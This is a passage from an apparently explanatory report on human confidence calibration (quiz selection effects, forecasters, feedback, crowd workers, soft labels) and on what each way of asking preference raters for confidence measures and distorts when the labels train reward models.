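The choice of questions can make people look overconfident. People who write quizzes like surprising facts, so rules of thumb that work well in everyday life often give wrong answers to their questions. Someone whose confidence matches how often those rules work in everyday life will then look overconfident on the quiz. To avoid this, a researcher can define a whole set, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and draw from it at random. Juslin and colleagues compared 35 groups of participants who had answered randomly drawn questions with 95 groups whose questions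 had been chosen otherwise.

| | Random questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 64% |
| Overconfidence | 1 point | 9 points |
| Overconfidence on hard sets of equal difficulty | 5 points | 10 points |

Confidence was the same in both columns, but accuracy differed. The last row compares sets on which accuracy was about 65%. The columns still differ there, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference between them. Some overconfidence does remain on hard random questions.

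Another reason is that errors in reporting confidence can go only one way at the ends of the scale. On a scale from 50% to 100%, a person whose real confidence is 50% can only err upwards, and a person who is certain can only err downwards. Juslin and colleagues fitted a model of such errors to nearly 40,000 responses from their laboratory and estimated a standard deviation of about 14 points. Errors of that size alone would produce 6 points of overconfidence on questions where people can only guess, and 6 points of underconfidence on questions that everyone gets right.

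Another problem is that plotting overconfidence against accuracy gives a downward slope even without a psychological cause. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a group that is unlucky with its questions gets a low accuracy and a high overconfidence. Estimating accuracy on half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half fixes this.

Juslin and colleagues applied both corrections to 17 datasets of their own. The slope in the table is the change in overconfidence for each one-point rise in accuracy.

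| Correction | Slope | Variance in overconfidence explained by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 | 51% |
| Scale ends | −0.41 | 31% |
| Separate halves | −0.42 | 23% |
| Both | −0.20 | 6% |

The final slope has a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.07, so it is compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation used each dataset twice, with the halves swapped. *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) derives the conditions under which the hard-easy effect must appear and concludes that judges of every type will show it in almost all cases. Finding it in a group of raters is therefore weak evidence of how they think.

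A psychologist may treat random errors at the ends of the scale as an artifact, but those errors are still in a developer's labels, and a model trained on the labels will learn from them. The choice of questions also matters. If a developer switches from comparisons between two ordinary models to pairs of responses that a reward model can't separate, raters' agreement may fall while their confidence stays roughly the same, just as confidence stayed at 73% in both columns above. Gold questions can mislead in the opposite direction, because developers tend to pick comparisons with an obvious answer. Raters may look underconfident on these, which doesn't show how well calibrated they are on close calls.

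Better analysis removes only the arithmetic problem, which is worth avoiding when comparing easy with hard prompts or good with bad raters.

### The strength and weight of evidence

Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin proposed that people are overconfident in some situations and underconfident in others because they focus on how extreme the evidence looks (its strength) and not enough on how reliable it is (its weight). For example, a glowing letter of recommendation is strong evidence, but it has little weight if the writer barely knows the candidate. Tversky's 1990 report, *Decision Under Conflict*, sets out this explanation and includes a draft of their paper, which appeared in 1992.

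A coin shows the difference exactly. Suppose that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and that before tossing it we have no idea which side. After some tosses, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{heads is the favored side}) = \sigma(d \ln 1.5),$$

where $d$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Three heads in three tosses give $d = 3$ and a probability of 77%. Ten heads in 17 tosses also give $d = 3$, and so exactly the same probability. But 100% heads looks far more impressive than 59% heads. In Griffin and Tversky's experiments of this kind, people gave probabilities that were too high for small samples with extreme proportions, and too low for large samples with moderate ones.

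The theory explains the hard-easy effect in general knowledge less convincingly. Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare American states by population, voting rate and level of education, and found overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues point out that accuracy on these topics was 68%, 51% and 49%, low enough for overconfidence to appear however people formed their judgments. They conclude that their corrected results, if right, refute the theory. This objection largely doesn't apply to the coin experiments, because the correct probability there comes from a formula and not from a choice of questions. Errors at the ends of a scale also can't explain why people respond differently to two samples with the same correct probability.

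If the account carries over to preference rating, raters will be most overconfident when a difference is striking but they have little basis for judging whether it matters. For example, a rater who knows little about tax law might compare two answers to a tax question and be impressed by one because it has neat headings and a list of citations, which the rater doesn't open. Raters would be more likely to be underconfident when they have checked both answers thoroughly and found a small but real difference. These predictions are extrapolated from examples involving coins and letters of recommendation, but a developer could test them by recording how long raters spend checking.

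### Predicting choices instead of facts

Griffin and Tversky also studied people's predictions of their own opinions, which are closer to preference rating than general-knowledge questions are. They gave 60 Stanford students pairs of statements, such as that the price of gas should rise to encourage saving energy or that it should be left to market forces, and asked how likely they were to choose each statement in a later poll. When the students took the poll a couple of months later, they made the predicted choice 87% of the time, compared with their average confidence of 81%.

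A comparable group of 111 students predicted public events over the following two weeks, such as whether a football team would avoid losing its next two games. Their confidence averaged 77% and their accuracy 62%. Both studies used the same response scale, so a general habit of choosing high or low numbers can't explain why one group was underconfident and the other overconfident.

Tversky reports two more cases in which people were underconfident about their own behavior. When 24 colleagues were deciding between job offers, their average confidence in which job they would take was 66%, but 23 of them took the job they had thought more likely. In a series of prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player can cooperate or compete, people were slightly underconfident when predicting their own choices and overconfident when predicting those of someone they had just met. Griffin and Tversky explain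 the underconfidence by arguing that people have a great deal of evidence about themselves, even when the arguments on each side are nearly balanced.

By contrast, the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments by Lee Ross and colleagues in which people predicted their own behavior and that of others. Across more than 10,000 judgments, they were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 percent. One possible reason for the different results is that behavior depends on circumstances nobody can foresee, while a choice between two statements depends mostly on opinions the person already holds.

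If preference raters resemble Griffin and Tversky's participants, they could be underconfident about repeating a choice and overconfident about whether a stranger would agree with it. But judgments of model responses may be less settled than political opinions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated their choice only 68% of the time after three days, compared with 87% for the students after months. The raters would have been underconfident only if they had estimated their chance of repeating a choice at below 68%.

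### Calibration in perception

Perceptual judgments are like preference judgments in that people make many of them quickly and often can't say how. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1960 experiment by Clarke in which five listeners heard one of five words through noise, named the word and chose one of five confidence ranges. The listeners first took 12 practice tests of 75 words each and scored their own results to adjust how they used the ranges.

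All five listeners seemed well calibrated when their results were averaged over the five words, but they tended to be overconfident on words that were hard to make out and underconfident on easy ones. Practice had improved the average without removing these errors. In another experiment, four people each completed 1,200 trials judging whether a signal was present in noise, and only one was even remotely calibrated.

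Researchers have disagreed about whether the same theory can explain confidence in perceptual judgments and in answers to general-knowledge questions. According to Harvey (1997), some hold that perceptual judgments show only underconfidence and must depend on a different mechanism, while others have found overconfidence in perception too and prefer a single theory. Clarke's listeners showed both underconfidence and overconfidence.

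Clarke's study is a reason to check preference raters' calibration separately for each kind of prompt. Raters who are right on 80% of the judgments they give 80% confidence could still be overconfident about code and underconfident about chat, and a soft label of 0.8 would then be wrong for both. Clarke's listeners also had the advantage of being able to score hundreds of their own answers against the words actually spoken, which preference raters can't do.

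### Forecasters

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of good calibration. In 1906 Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, published results for 1,951 weather predictions that he had graded by how sure he was. Predictions graded 5 ("almost certain to be verified") came true 98.5% of the time, those graded 4 ("normal probability") 93.8%, and those graded 3 ("doubtful") 78.7%. Cooke defined each grade in words without stating a probability, as most preference scales do with their levels.

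Later weather forecasters stated probabilities. Lichtenstein and colleagues report data that the United States Weather Bureau collected across the country in 1967 and 1968. For the period immediately after the forecast, the stated chance of rain or snow differed from the observed frequency by an average of 3 percentage points, over more than 16,800 forecasts. For a later period, the difference was 5 points. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed this good calibration to the forecasters' years of experience with probabilities and to their making real forecasts on the job.

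Even weather forecasters can look miscalibrated if the event isn't clearly defined. In Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether forecasters meant to count a trace, less than a hundredth of an inch, as rain. Their forecasts for the next six hours were very well calibrated if traces counted, but too high if they didn't. Their forecasts for the next 12 hours were very well calibrated if traces didn't count, but too low if they did. Preference raters face a larger version of this problem, because "better" can mean more accurate, more helpful or more pleasant to read.

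People may also misreport their confidence when some errors have worse consequences than others. Eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain at most probability levels. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the public forgives a forecast of rain that doesn't come more readily than a failure to predict rain. Raters may similarly adjust their answers if their employer questions some grades more than others.

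Political forecasting is harder, with fewer repetitions of the same event. In 2014 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported on the first two years of a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict geopolitical events. Mellers's group tested three ways to improve volunteers' forecasts. Training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Teaming let forecasters share information and discuss their reasons. Tracking put the best 2% from the first year into elite teams. All three improved both calibration and resolution. The group also combined individual forecasts statistically, using methods that included pushing the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1.

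Training would be the easiest of these to copy. A developer could show new raters how often others agree on each kind of comparison, which would give them a starting point like the forecasters' base rates. The OpenAI researchers did something partly similar to teaming when they discussed their comparisons, and they agreed far more often afterwards. But discussion makes judgments less independent, so agreement within a team is a poor test of whether its members were calibrated. Tracking requires knowing who was right. Tournament forecasts can eventually be checked against events, but a developer has to decide whose judgment to treat as correct.

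### What feedback does

Feedback can improve calibration within a task. In a 1958 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, Adams and Adams asked people whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, with 156 pairs in each of five sessions. After each session, 14 participants saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Their average calibration error fell by 48% between the first and last sessions. Among six people who saw only a count of their answers, the average error rose by 36%.

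A 1962 experiment by Oskamp compared two kinds of training. Psychology students used personality profiles to judge whether 200 hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases, and then judged them again. After the first 50 profiles of the second round, half the students learned four simple diagnostic rules, and over the next 50 they found out which of their answers were right. The other half saw their calibration after every 50 profiles and discussed how to improve it.

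| Training | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic rules | 67% to 73% | 78%, unchanged | 0.17 to 0.10 |
| Feedback on calibration | 68%, unchanged | 78% to 74% | 0.15 to 0.11 |

The first group became better calibrated because their accuracy rose to match their confidence, while the second group lowered their confidence without getting better at the task. For preference data, clearer guidelines might therefore improve calibration at least as much as lessons about probability, and would also make the raters' choices more reliable.

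It is less certain how far calibration training carries over to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found modest improvement in several related tasks and none in two others. Cutting the training to three sessions gave the same pattern. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training. Training raters on trivia may not improve their calibration when they choose which of two poems they prefer.

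In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) explain mathematically why feedback matters. A person who learns the outcome of every earlier event before judging the next one should always expect to be calibrated. Without feedback, a person judging a set of similar events should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

Preference judgments often aren't independent in this sense. Suppose a rater doesn't know whether the guidelines favor short answers, and thinks either reading equally likely. The rater will match the reference on 95% of comparisons if they guess the right reading and 65% if they don't, so their confidence in each judgment should be 80%. After a thousand comparisons, the observed rate will be near either 95% or 65%, and the rater will look miscalibrated despite having reasoned correctly. Learning the reference answers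 to the first few dozen comparisons would largely settle which reading was right.

Giving feedback on calibration itself takes many more answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 80% when the right figure is 70%, and 20% when it is 35%. On a 100-question test, this person could have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. They warn that feedback from too few questions can lead people to correct for the opposite of the error they are making. A training course of eight sessions with 100 to 200 questions each would need 800 to 1,600 questions with settled answers. A developer could reuse gold questions across raters, but each rater would still need to answer hundreds of them.

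### Experts

Expertise helps people answer correctly, but it doesn't reliably help them judge how likely they are to be right. Oskamp's study also included 23 trainees and 21 experienced clinical psychologists, and both groups were generally overconfident. In another experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students answered 76% of each set correctly and were no better calibrated in their own field.

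People who consider themselves experts can be worse calibrated on their chosen subject. Tversky describes an experiment with Chip Heath on 23 students who rated themselves knowledgeable about politics but not football, or the reverse. The students predicted the results of 20 football games and of the 1988 presidential election in 20 states, under a scoring rule that rewarded honest probabilities. The researchers compared predictions from the two subjects that had the same stated confidence. Confidence averaged 69%, but the students were right 64% of the time in their weak subject and only 60% in their strong one. With so few students, the exact difference means little, but the result is a reason not to trust a rater's high confidence just because the rater claims to know the field.

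Roger Cooke's "classical model" of expert judgment takes measured performance as the guide instead. Experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. For each uncertain quantity, the expert gives three values: one with a 5% chance of being too high, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If the observed shares over $N$ questions are $s_i$ and the expected shares are $p_i$, the model calculates

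$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, show at least this large a mismatch between stated probabilities and outcomes. With 20 questions, the true value should fall outside the expert's outer limits about twice. If that happens six times, three at each end, the score is about 0.10. If it happens ten times, five at each end, the score is about 0.0001. A second score measures how informative the expert's ranges are, so experts can't do well just by making every range very wide. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a threshold.

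Weights fitted to the seed questions will look good on those same questions, so in 2017 Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke tested them on questions left out of the fitting, using 33 professional studies. With 80% of the seed questions used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting on a combined measure of calibration and informativeness in 26 of the 33 studies. The gain came from narrower, more informative ranges, while equal weighting did better on calibration alone.

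A developer could weight preference raters in the same way, with gold questions as seeds. But when the question is which of two essays is better, the gold answer is one that somebody at the company chose, not a fact like the cost of a dam. The method would therefore downweight raters with different but stable tastes along with careless ones, which makes it safer for factual errors and code than for style.

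### Crowd workers

Crowd workers are the closest match to many preference raters, since they do short tasks for pay and seldom learn whether their answers were right. Satoshi Oyama and colleagues studied workers' confidence reports in 2013 and found that some workers were overconfident, some underconfident and some quite accurate. Oyama's team therefore modeled how each worker used the confidence scale, and estimated this together with the worker's error rates and the unknown true labels. Using confidence this way could make the combined labels more accurate in image labeling and two-choice questions.

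By contrast, a 2017 mathematical analysis by Qunwei Li and Pramod Varshney found that asking workers to report their confidence brought no further benefit when they could already skip questions they couldn't answer. Workers in this system answer simple yes-or-no questions, and each answer gets a weight chosen to maximize the crowd's accuracy. Skipping a question is already a crude way to report low confidence, which may be why asking for confidence added nothing in this setting. Both studies aimed to recover one correct label, whereas a developer may also want to know whether 60% or 90% of people prefer a response.

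Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, compared workers' stated probabilities with a full distribution of votes. They asked 248 workers to label small, blurry photographs, choosing mostly ones that earlier workers had disagreed on. Each worker gave the most likely category with a probability, could add a second, and marked any impossible categories. The researchers also instructed them to consider how 100 other workers might respond.

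For each photograph, Collins and colleagues averaged the answers of about six workers and measured how spread out the result was across categories. This spread had a correlation of 0.596 with the spread of about 51 ordinary votes, so the workers' probabilities carried information about which images divide people. But the correlation would be the same if every worker overstated the uncertainty by a constant factor, so it is evidence of resolution, not calibration. It also describes averages, and a single worker's answer would be noisier.

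The same researchers point out that honest workers can vote unanimously even when none of them is confident. If every worker is 51% sure that a picture shows a truck and 49% sure that it shows a car, all of them will vote for the truck, but their average confidence will be only 51%. Judged against other workers' votes, they would seem extremely underconfident. The same would happen in preference data whenever all raters notice the same slight advantage in one response.

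Simpler reports of doubt also broadly follow disagreement. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 workers label images of handwritten digits and deliberately ambiguous images by marking each digit from 0 to 9 as "yes", "no" or "unsure". On average, 14% of the workers who saw a handwritten digit were unsure about at least one option, compared with 42% for the ambiguous images. Workers agreed unanimously on 60% of the handwritten digits and 19% of the ambiguous images. Because the two sets are very different, this doesn't show that workers were more often unsure about the disputed images within either set.

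Workers who perform badly may be especially poor judges of their own performance. Ujwal Gadiraju and colleagues reported in 2017 that crowd workers often misjudge their competence and take on tasks beyond it. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's general-knowledge experiments, the people who knew least were substantially overconfident on the hardest questions. If the same holds for preference raters, weighting votes by stated confidence would give too much influence to some of the least reliable people.

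But sorting people by their score exaggerates this pattern, through the same arithmetic problem that Juslin and colleagues describe. Suppose every rater in a large group has a true accuracy of 70% and always reports 70% confidence, so all are perfectly calibrated. If each answers 20 gold questions, the lowest-scoring quarter will average about 57% correct by luck alone and appear 13 points overconfident, while the highest-scoring quarter will appear underconfident. To find the raters who truly overrate themselves, a developer should select low scorers with one set of gold questions and measure their overconfidence with another.

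## Which way of asking gives the most usable answer?

Weather forecasters state percentages, while most preference raters choose from phrases such as "slightly better". The format determines which quantity a rater reports, and therefore how a developer can use the answer. A developer can correct miscalibrated numbers later, but can't recover a distinction that the format didn't let raters make.

| Format | What it measures | Likely distortion | Extra effort |
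|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal levels | Strength or confidence, depending on the wording | The same word means different things to different people | One click |
| Numbered scale, such as 1 to 7 | Whatever the labels at its ends describe | Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in the rater's mind | One click |
| Slider or text box, 0–100% | A probability | People round to tens, and a slider's starting position may influence them | A few seconds |
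| Choice, then 50–100% | Confidence in one's own choice | No way to report second thoughts | Two clicks |
| One scale, 0–100% for response A | The probability that A is better | Some people may use 0% to mean "no idea" | One answer |
| Tie option | Whether the difference is too small to call | Raters may use it to avoid hard comparisons | None |
| "What share of raters would agree?" | A prediction of other people's votes | Raters may report their own opinion instead | A few seconds |

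### Words and numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but in their written report they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favorable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) begins with this story and goes on to discuss official definitions of such phrases, which also differ. "Almost certain" starts at 86% in one set of American intelligence guidelines and at 95% in another.

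Labels such as "better" and "slightly better" are vague, and raters from different vendors may already use them differently. Words still seem to rank judgments about as well as numbers do. In *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, 634 people each attempted 16 lineup identifications and reported their confidence on a numeric scale, on a verbal scale or in their own words. Verbal reports were as good a guide to accuracy as numeric ones, as earlier studies had also found. Tekin and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between confidence and accuracy*, compared verbal scales with and without numbers, and scales with two levels and four. High confidence went with high accuracy in every version. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* compares a 0–100% scale with two seven-point rating scales and finds the rating scales just as reliable.

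A developer who only wants to find the surest labels therefore probably loses little by asking for confidence in words. For soft labels, the developer also has to check the words against votes to learn what probability each one corresponds to. Percentages need the same check, since a rater who says 90% may not be right 90% of the time.

### How many levels carry information

Friedman and colleagues tested how much less accurate the volunteers in the geopolitical forecasting tournament would have been with a coarser scale. They took 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, rounded each one to the midpoint of its level on the coarser scale and recalculated the Brier scores. With three levels, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% becomes 83%. The table shows how much the average Brier score worsened.

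| Forecasters | Seven equal levels | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 12% | 31% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Trained groups | 3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2%) | 40% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large partly because their original scores were very good, so even a small loss is a large fraction of the score. For everyone else, seven levels kept nearly all the accuracy.

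For each question, Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of levels at which rounding did no detectable harm, and the average was 6.1. Individual superforecasters could use 11.3 levels on average, but the regression estimate for an ordinary forecaster of average skill is only about 3.6. That estimate may be too low, because small losses are hard to detect in one person's forecasts.

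These seven levels cover 0% to 100%. A rater who has already picked a winner needs only the upper half, which contains three or four of them. The Llama 2 scale already has four levels of strength for each response, and the HelpSteer scale has three.

A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose raters are calibrated and their confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If the scale has $k$ equal levels and the developer uses the middle of each, the share of resolution lost is

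$$\frac{\text{variance within levels}}{\text{total variance}} = \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

A confidence scale with two levels loses 25% of the resolution, three levels lose 11%, four lose 6% and ten lose 1%. Going from one level to three matters far more than going from four to a hundred. *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship* (2017), a study of recognition memory, found that the range of the scale made no difference to how confidence related to accuracy.

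People rarely use a fine scale in full. In the tournament, 49% of forecasts were multiples of 10%, and another 25% were other multiples of 5%. A slider's starting position could also influence the rater's answer. *Confidence and Accuracy* (Nemestothy, 2024) describes an experiment in which judges gave longer sentences after rolling high numbers on loaded dice. A handle that starts at 75% could have a similar effect on raters, so it would be safer to show no handle until the rater clicks.

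A top option of "95% or more" may be more useful than "100%", because a soft label of 100% is the same as a hard label. Nearly a fifth of the tournament forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Rounding the most extreme forecasts to seven levels made the average score worse but slightly improved the median, because it made some overconfident forecasts less extreme.

### One scale or two steps

A rater can pick the better of two responses and then state a confidence from 50% to 100%, which psychologists call the half-range method. On a full-range scale, from 0% to 100%, the rater can either state how likely response A is to be better or choose a response first and then state how likely that choice is to be right. If the rater chooses first, an answer below 50% means they now think the other response is more likely to be better.

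Weber and Brewer (2003), in *The effect of judgment type and confidence scale on confidence-accuracy calibration*, compared half-range and full-range confidence scales in face recognition. The half-range scale gave better calibration. On the full-range scale, confidence was related to accuracy only from 50% upwards, so the lower half of the scale added nothing useful. Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, compared three ways of asking about basketball games and general knowledge, and according to Nemestothy, their results favored the full range.

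In Nemestothy's experiment, 232 people answered two-choice general-knowledge questions, each using one of three confidence scales. One scale ran from 100% sure of one answer, through 50%, to 100% sure of the other. It has the same layout as preference scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better".

| Scale | People | Average Brier score | Average time for the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, then 50–100% | 76 | 0.124 | 511 seconds |
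| 0–100% for one given answer | 73 | 0.179 | 400 seconds |
| 100–50–100% | 83 | 0.192 | 494 seconds |

The half-range group scored clearly better than the other two groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. But Nemestothy doesn't split the Brier score into its parts, so the group may have scored better because it gave more correct answers, not because it judged its confidence better.

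Misreading the full-range scale probably isn't the main explanation. Someone who has no idea and answers 0% instead of 50% can expect a Brier score of 0.5 rather than 0.25, so about 22% of answers would have to contain this mistake to produce the whole gap of 0.055. The third scale has no 0% to misread, and it did no better. Extra time doesn't explain the gap well either, since people using the third scale took almost as long as the half-range group. Nemestothy suggests that separating the two questions helps people concentrate on each.

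The evidence is mixed and comes from questions with right answers, but it tends to favor asking for the choice first and then the confidence. Most preference scales collect both at once.

### Soft labels from single raters: CIFAR-10S

Collins and colleagues asked each photograph labeller for the probabilities of the top one or two categories and a list of impossible ones. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, contains 6,200 soft labels for 1,000 photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of object. If a labeller gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers divided the remaining 10% among the other categories that the labeller hadn't ruled out.

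Each worker saw two photographs twice. About 7% changed their top category, and those who kept it changed its probability by an average of 6 points, so the answers were fairly stable within a session.

Collins and colleagues compared these labels with CIFAR-10H, an earlier dataset in which about 51 people per photograph each picked one category. They trained three kinds of image classifier on 7,000 photographs and varied the labels of only 900 of them. The table shows how well the classifiers then predicted held-out CIFAR-10H votes. Lower scores are better in both columns.

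| Labels for the 900 photographs | Prediction loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 2.026 | 0.277 |
| Equal probability for all ten categories | 1.599 | 0.203 |
| Average of about 51 votes | 1.325 | 0.201 |
| Average of about six soft labels | 1.369 | 0.203 |

Six soft labels did about as well as 51 votes, and both gave much better predictions than hard labels. However, we can infer little about the workers from the improvement in calibration, because uninformative labels that gave every category equal probability reduced calibration error just as much.

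The advantage was larger with only one worker per photograph, as in most preference datasets. On test images altered slightly to mislead the classifiers, training on single soft labels gave a loss of 12.6, compared with 19.2 for single votes. But softness alone may explain much of this advantage too. Spreading 5% of each original hard label evenly over the categories, which needs no confidence question, brought the loss down to 7.0, compared with 8.4 for soft labels from all six workers. However, classifiers trained on the evenly spread labels were worse at predicting the workers' held-out soft labels, with a loss of 2.67 against 2.36.

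The typed probabilities also added little information beyond the workers' choice of categories. Prediction loss was 1.287 with the workers' own numbers and 1.300 when the researchers instead split the probability equally between each worker's top two categories, a difference well within the margin of error. Collins and colleagues conclude that the probabilities are useful, but given their results, the much simpler question of which two categories are most likely might work nearly as well.

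The median worker needed 32 seconds per photograph to answer the detailed questions, compared with 1.8 seconds for a plain vote. Six soft labels therefore took 192 seconds of work and 51 votes took 92, so the detailed method needed fewer workers but more total working time.

Preference data is different because raters spend most of their time reading. Collins and colleagues estimate 6.4 seconds per answer by dividing the 32 seconds by the five kinds of answer. If a rater needs three minutes to read two long responses, adding a confidence question that takes 6.4 seconds increases the work by about 4%, while adding a second rater doubles the work.

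### Yes, no or unsure

Pavlovic and colleagues had workers mark each digit "yes", "no" or "unsure" instead of stating numbers, reasoning that people's numerical estimates are poorly calibrated. They also preferred this to a list where workers tick everything that applies, because survey research has found that people tend to tick the first plausible option and consider the rest less carefully. Workers took about 12 seconds per image to give all ten answers.

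In the resulting soft label, "yes" counts as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5. A worker who answers "yes" for 4 and "unsure" for 9 therefore gives 67% to 4 and 33% to 9. The researchers averaged about six workers per image and tried counting "unsure" as 1 too.

Relabeling can improve a model simply by correcting wrong labels. The workers' most common answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the deliberately ambiguous images. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore also trained on hard labels that recorded only the workers' most common answer. The table shows results for LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on images that workers disagreed about. "Mismatch" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the workers' soft labels.

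| Training labels | Accuracy, handwritten | Mismatch, handwritten | Accuracy, ambiguous | Mismatch, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Workers' top answer | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Soft, "unsure" counts half | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |
| Soft, "unsure" counts fully | 77.2% | 0.66 | 65.5% | 0.47 |

Soft labels raised accuracy by three to five points over the workers' top answer and cut the mismatch by about half or more, so corrected labels can't explain the whole benefit.

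The last two rows are almost identical, so giving "unsure" less weight than "yes" made no visible difference. The study also didn't train on the average of one plain vote per worker, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from each worker's own doubts and how much from disagreement between workers. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to language tasks, where ambiguity has other causes.

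### Can "slightly better" mean 75%?

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the verbal levels but defining them numerically. The instructions would tell raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer this response. The developer could then use 0.75 as a soft label.

The method assumes that a comparison's average label across raters equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. If that share is 80%, three scales could all satisfy this assumption with labels that vary by different amounts.

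| Scale | Labels that raters give | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 1 from 80% of raters, 0 from 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| With a tie | 1 from 60%, 0.5 from 40% | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Five levels | 1 from 20%, 0.75 from 80% | 0.8 | 0.01 |

A model has less noise to fit when its labels vary less at random. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any scale that meets their assumption, a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise is never higher than it is with hard labels.

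They defend the assumption by appealing to the wisdom of crowds. In Francis Galton's example, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was 1,197 pounds when the true weight was 1,198. But averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. In the earlier example of two responses that are identical except for a spelling mistake, if every rater calls the clean one "slightly better", the average label is 75% even though nearly everyone prefers it, and adding raters won't correct the error.

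Under the new definition, those raters should choose "better" instead, even though "slightly" in its ordinary sense describes the difference accurately. On a comparison that splits people evenly, a rater who loves the short response should answer "same". Raters must therefore predict other people's preferences using labels that seem to describe their own. Asking directly how many raters out of 100 would choose A would be clearer.

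Liu and colleagues' experiments had no human raters, so they don't show whether raters can apply the definition. They treated a strong reward model's probabilities as the true population shares and generated labels that satisfied the assumption. Their five-level scale used 0.2 and 0.8 where the guideline has 25% and 75%. Moving from hard labels to five levels raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 76.7% to 81.0% for a small Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a small Gemma model. A developer could hope for these gains if raters' answers were right on average.

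The closest human evidence comes from CIFAR-10S, where workers had to keep 100 other workers in mind. Their answers tracked actual disagreement moderately well, so people have some idea of what others disagree about. But the workers were also entering probabilities for what the picture showed, and these differ from predicted votes whenever everyone leans slightly toward the same answer.

Koriat's students predicted which option most others would prefer. On questions that misled the majority, they were wrong more often when they were confident. Paying raters for accurately predicting their peers' choices might encourage more careful answers. Researchers could test the guideline directly by giving raters the definition, collecting independent votes on the comparisons they call "slightly better", and checking whether 75% of those votes favor the response the raters preferred.

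### Forced choices and ties

The HelpSteer developers left out a tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice, but raters might have used one for some of the close calls that reading order seems to have decided. Pavlovic and colleagues cite survey research in which an "unsure" option didn't encourage people to put in less effort, so the developers' concern may be exaggerated.

Liu and colleagues tested ties with their simulated labels, keeping the training set at 32,768 comparisons. When a quarter of the comparisons were ties, RewardBench accuracy stayed at about 77% for the Llama model and rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for the Gemma model. When half were ties, both models were slightly less accurate than with no ties. Training only on ties failed, as one would expect, since a model can fit them by giving every response the same score.

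Neither result is conclusive, but the decision matters less with the two-step format. A rater who must choose a response and can then report 50% confidence records both a lean and a tie, and the developer can decide later whether to use the lean.

### One comparison in three formats

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" Response A gives two sentences of advice, and response B gives a list of eight steps. A developer could ask about them in these ways:

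| Format | Sample wording | Quantity it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal levels | "Which response is better, and by how much?" Much better, better or slightly better, for A or for B | The size of the difference, in the rater's own units |
| Choice, then confidence | "Which response is more accurate? If a cleaning expert checked both, how likely is it that the expert would agree with you?" 50% (a guess), 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% or more | The chance of being right by an expert's standard |
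| Predicted share | "If 100 other raters judged these responses under the same guidelines, how many would choose A?" | The share of raters who prefer A |

Before running a pilot, the developer has to decide what the soft label should mean, because each format has an advantage when the test measures the quantity that format asks for. If the aim is to predict other raters' votes, the developer could draw comparisons at random from ordinary work and give each one to four raters. Three would each use a different format, and the fourth would only pick a winner. The developer should assign raters to formats at random and keep every vote.

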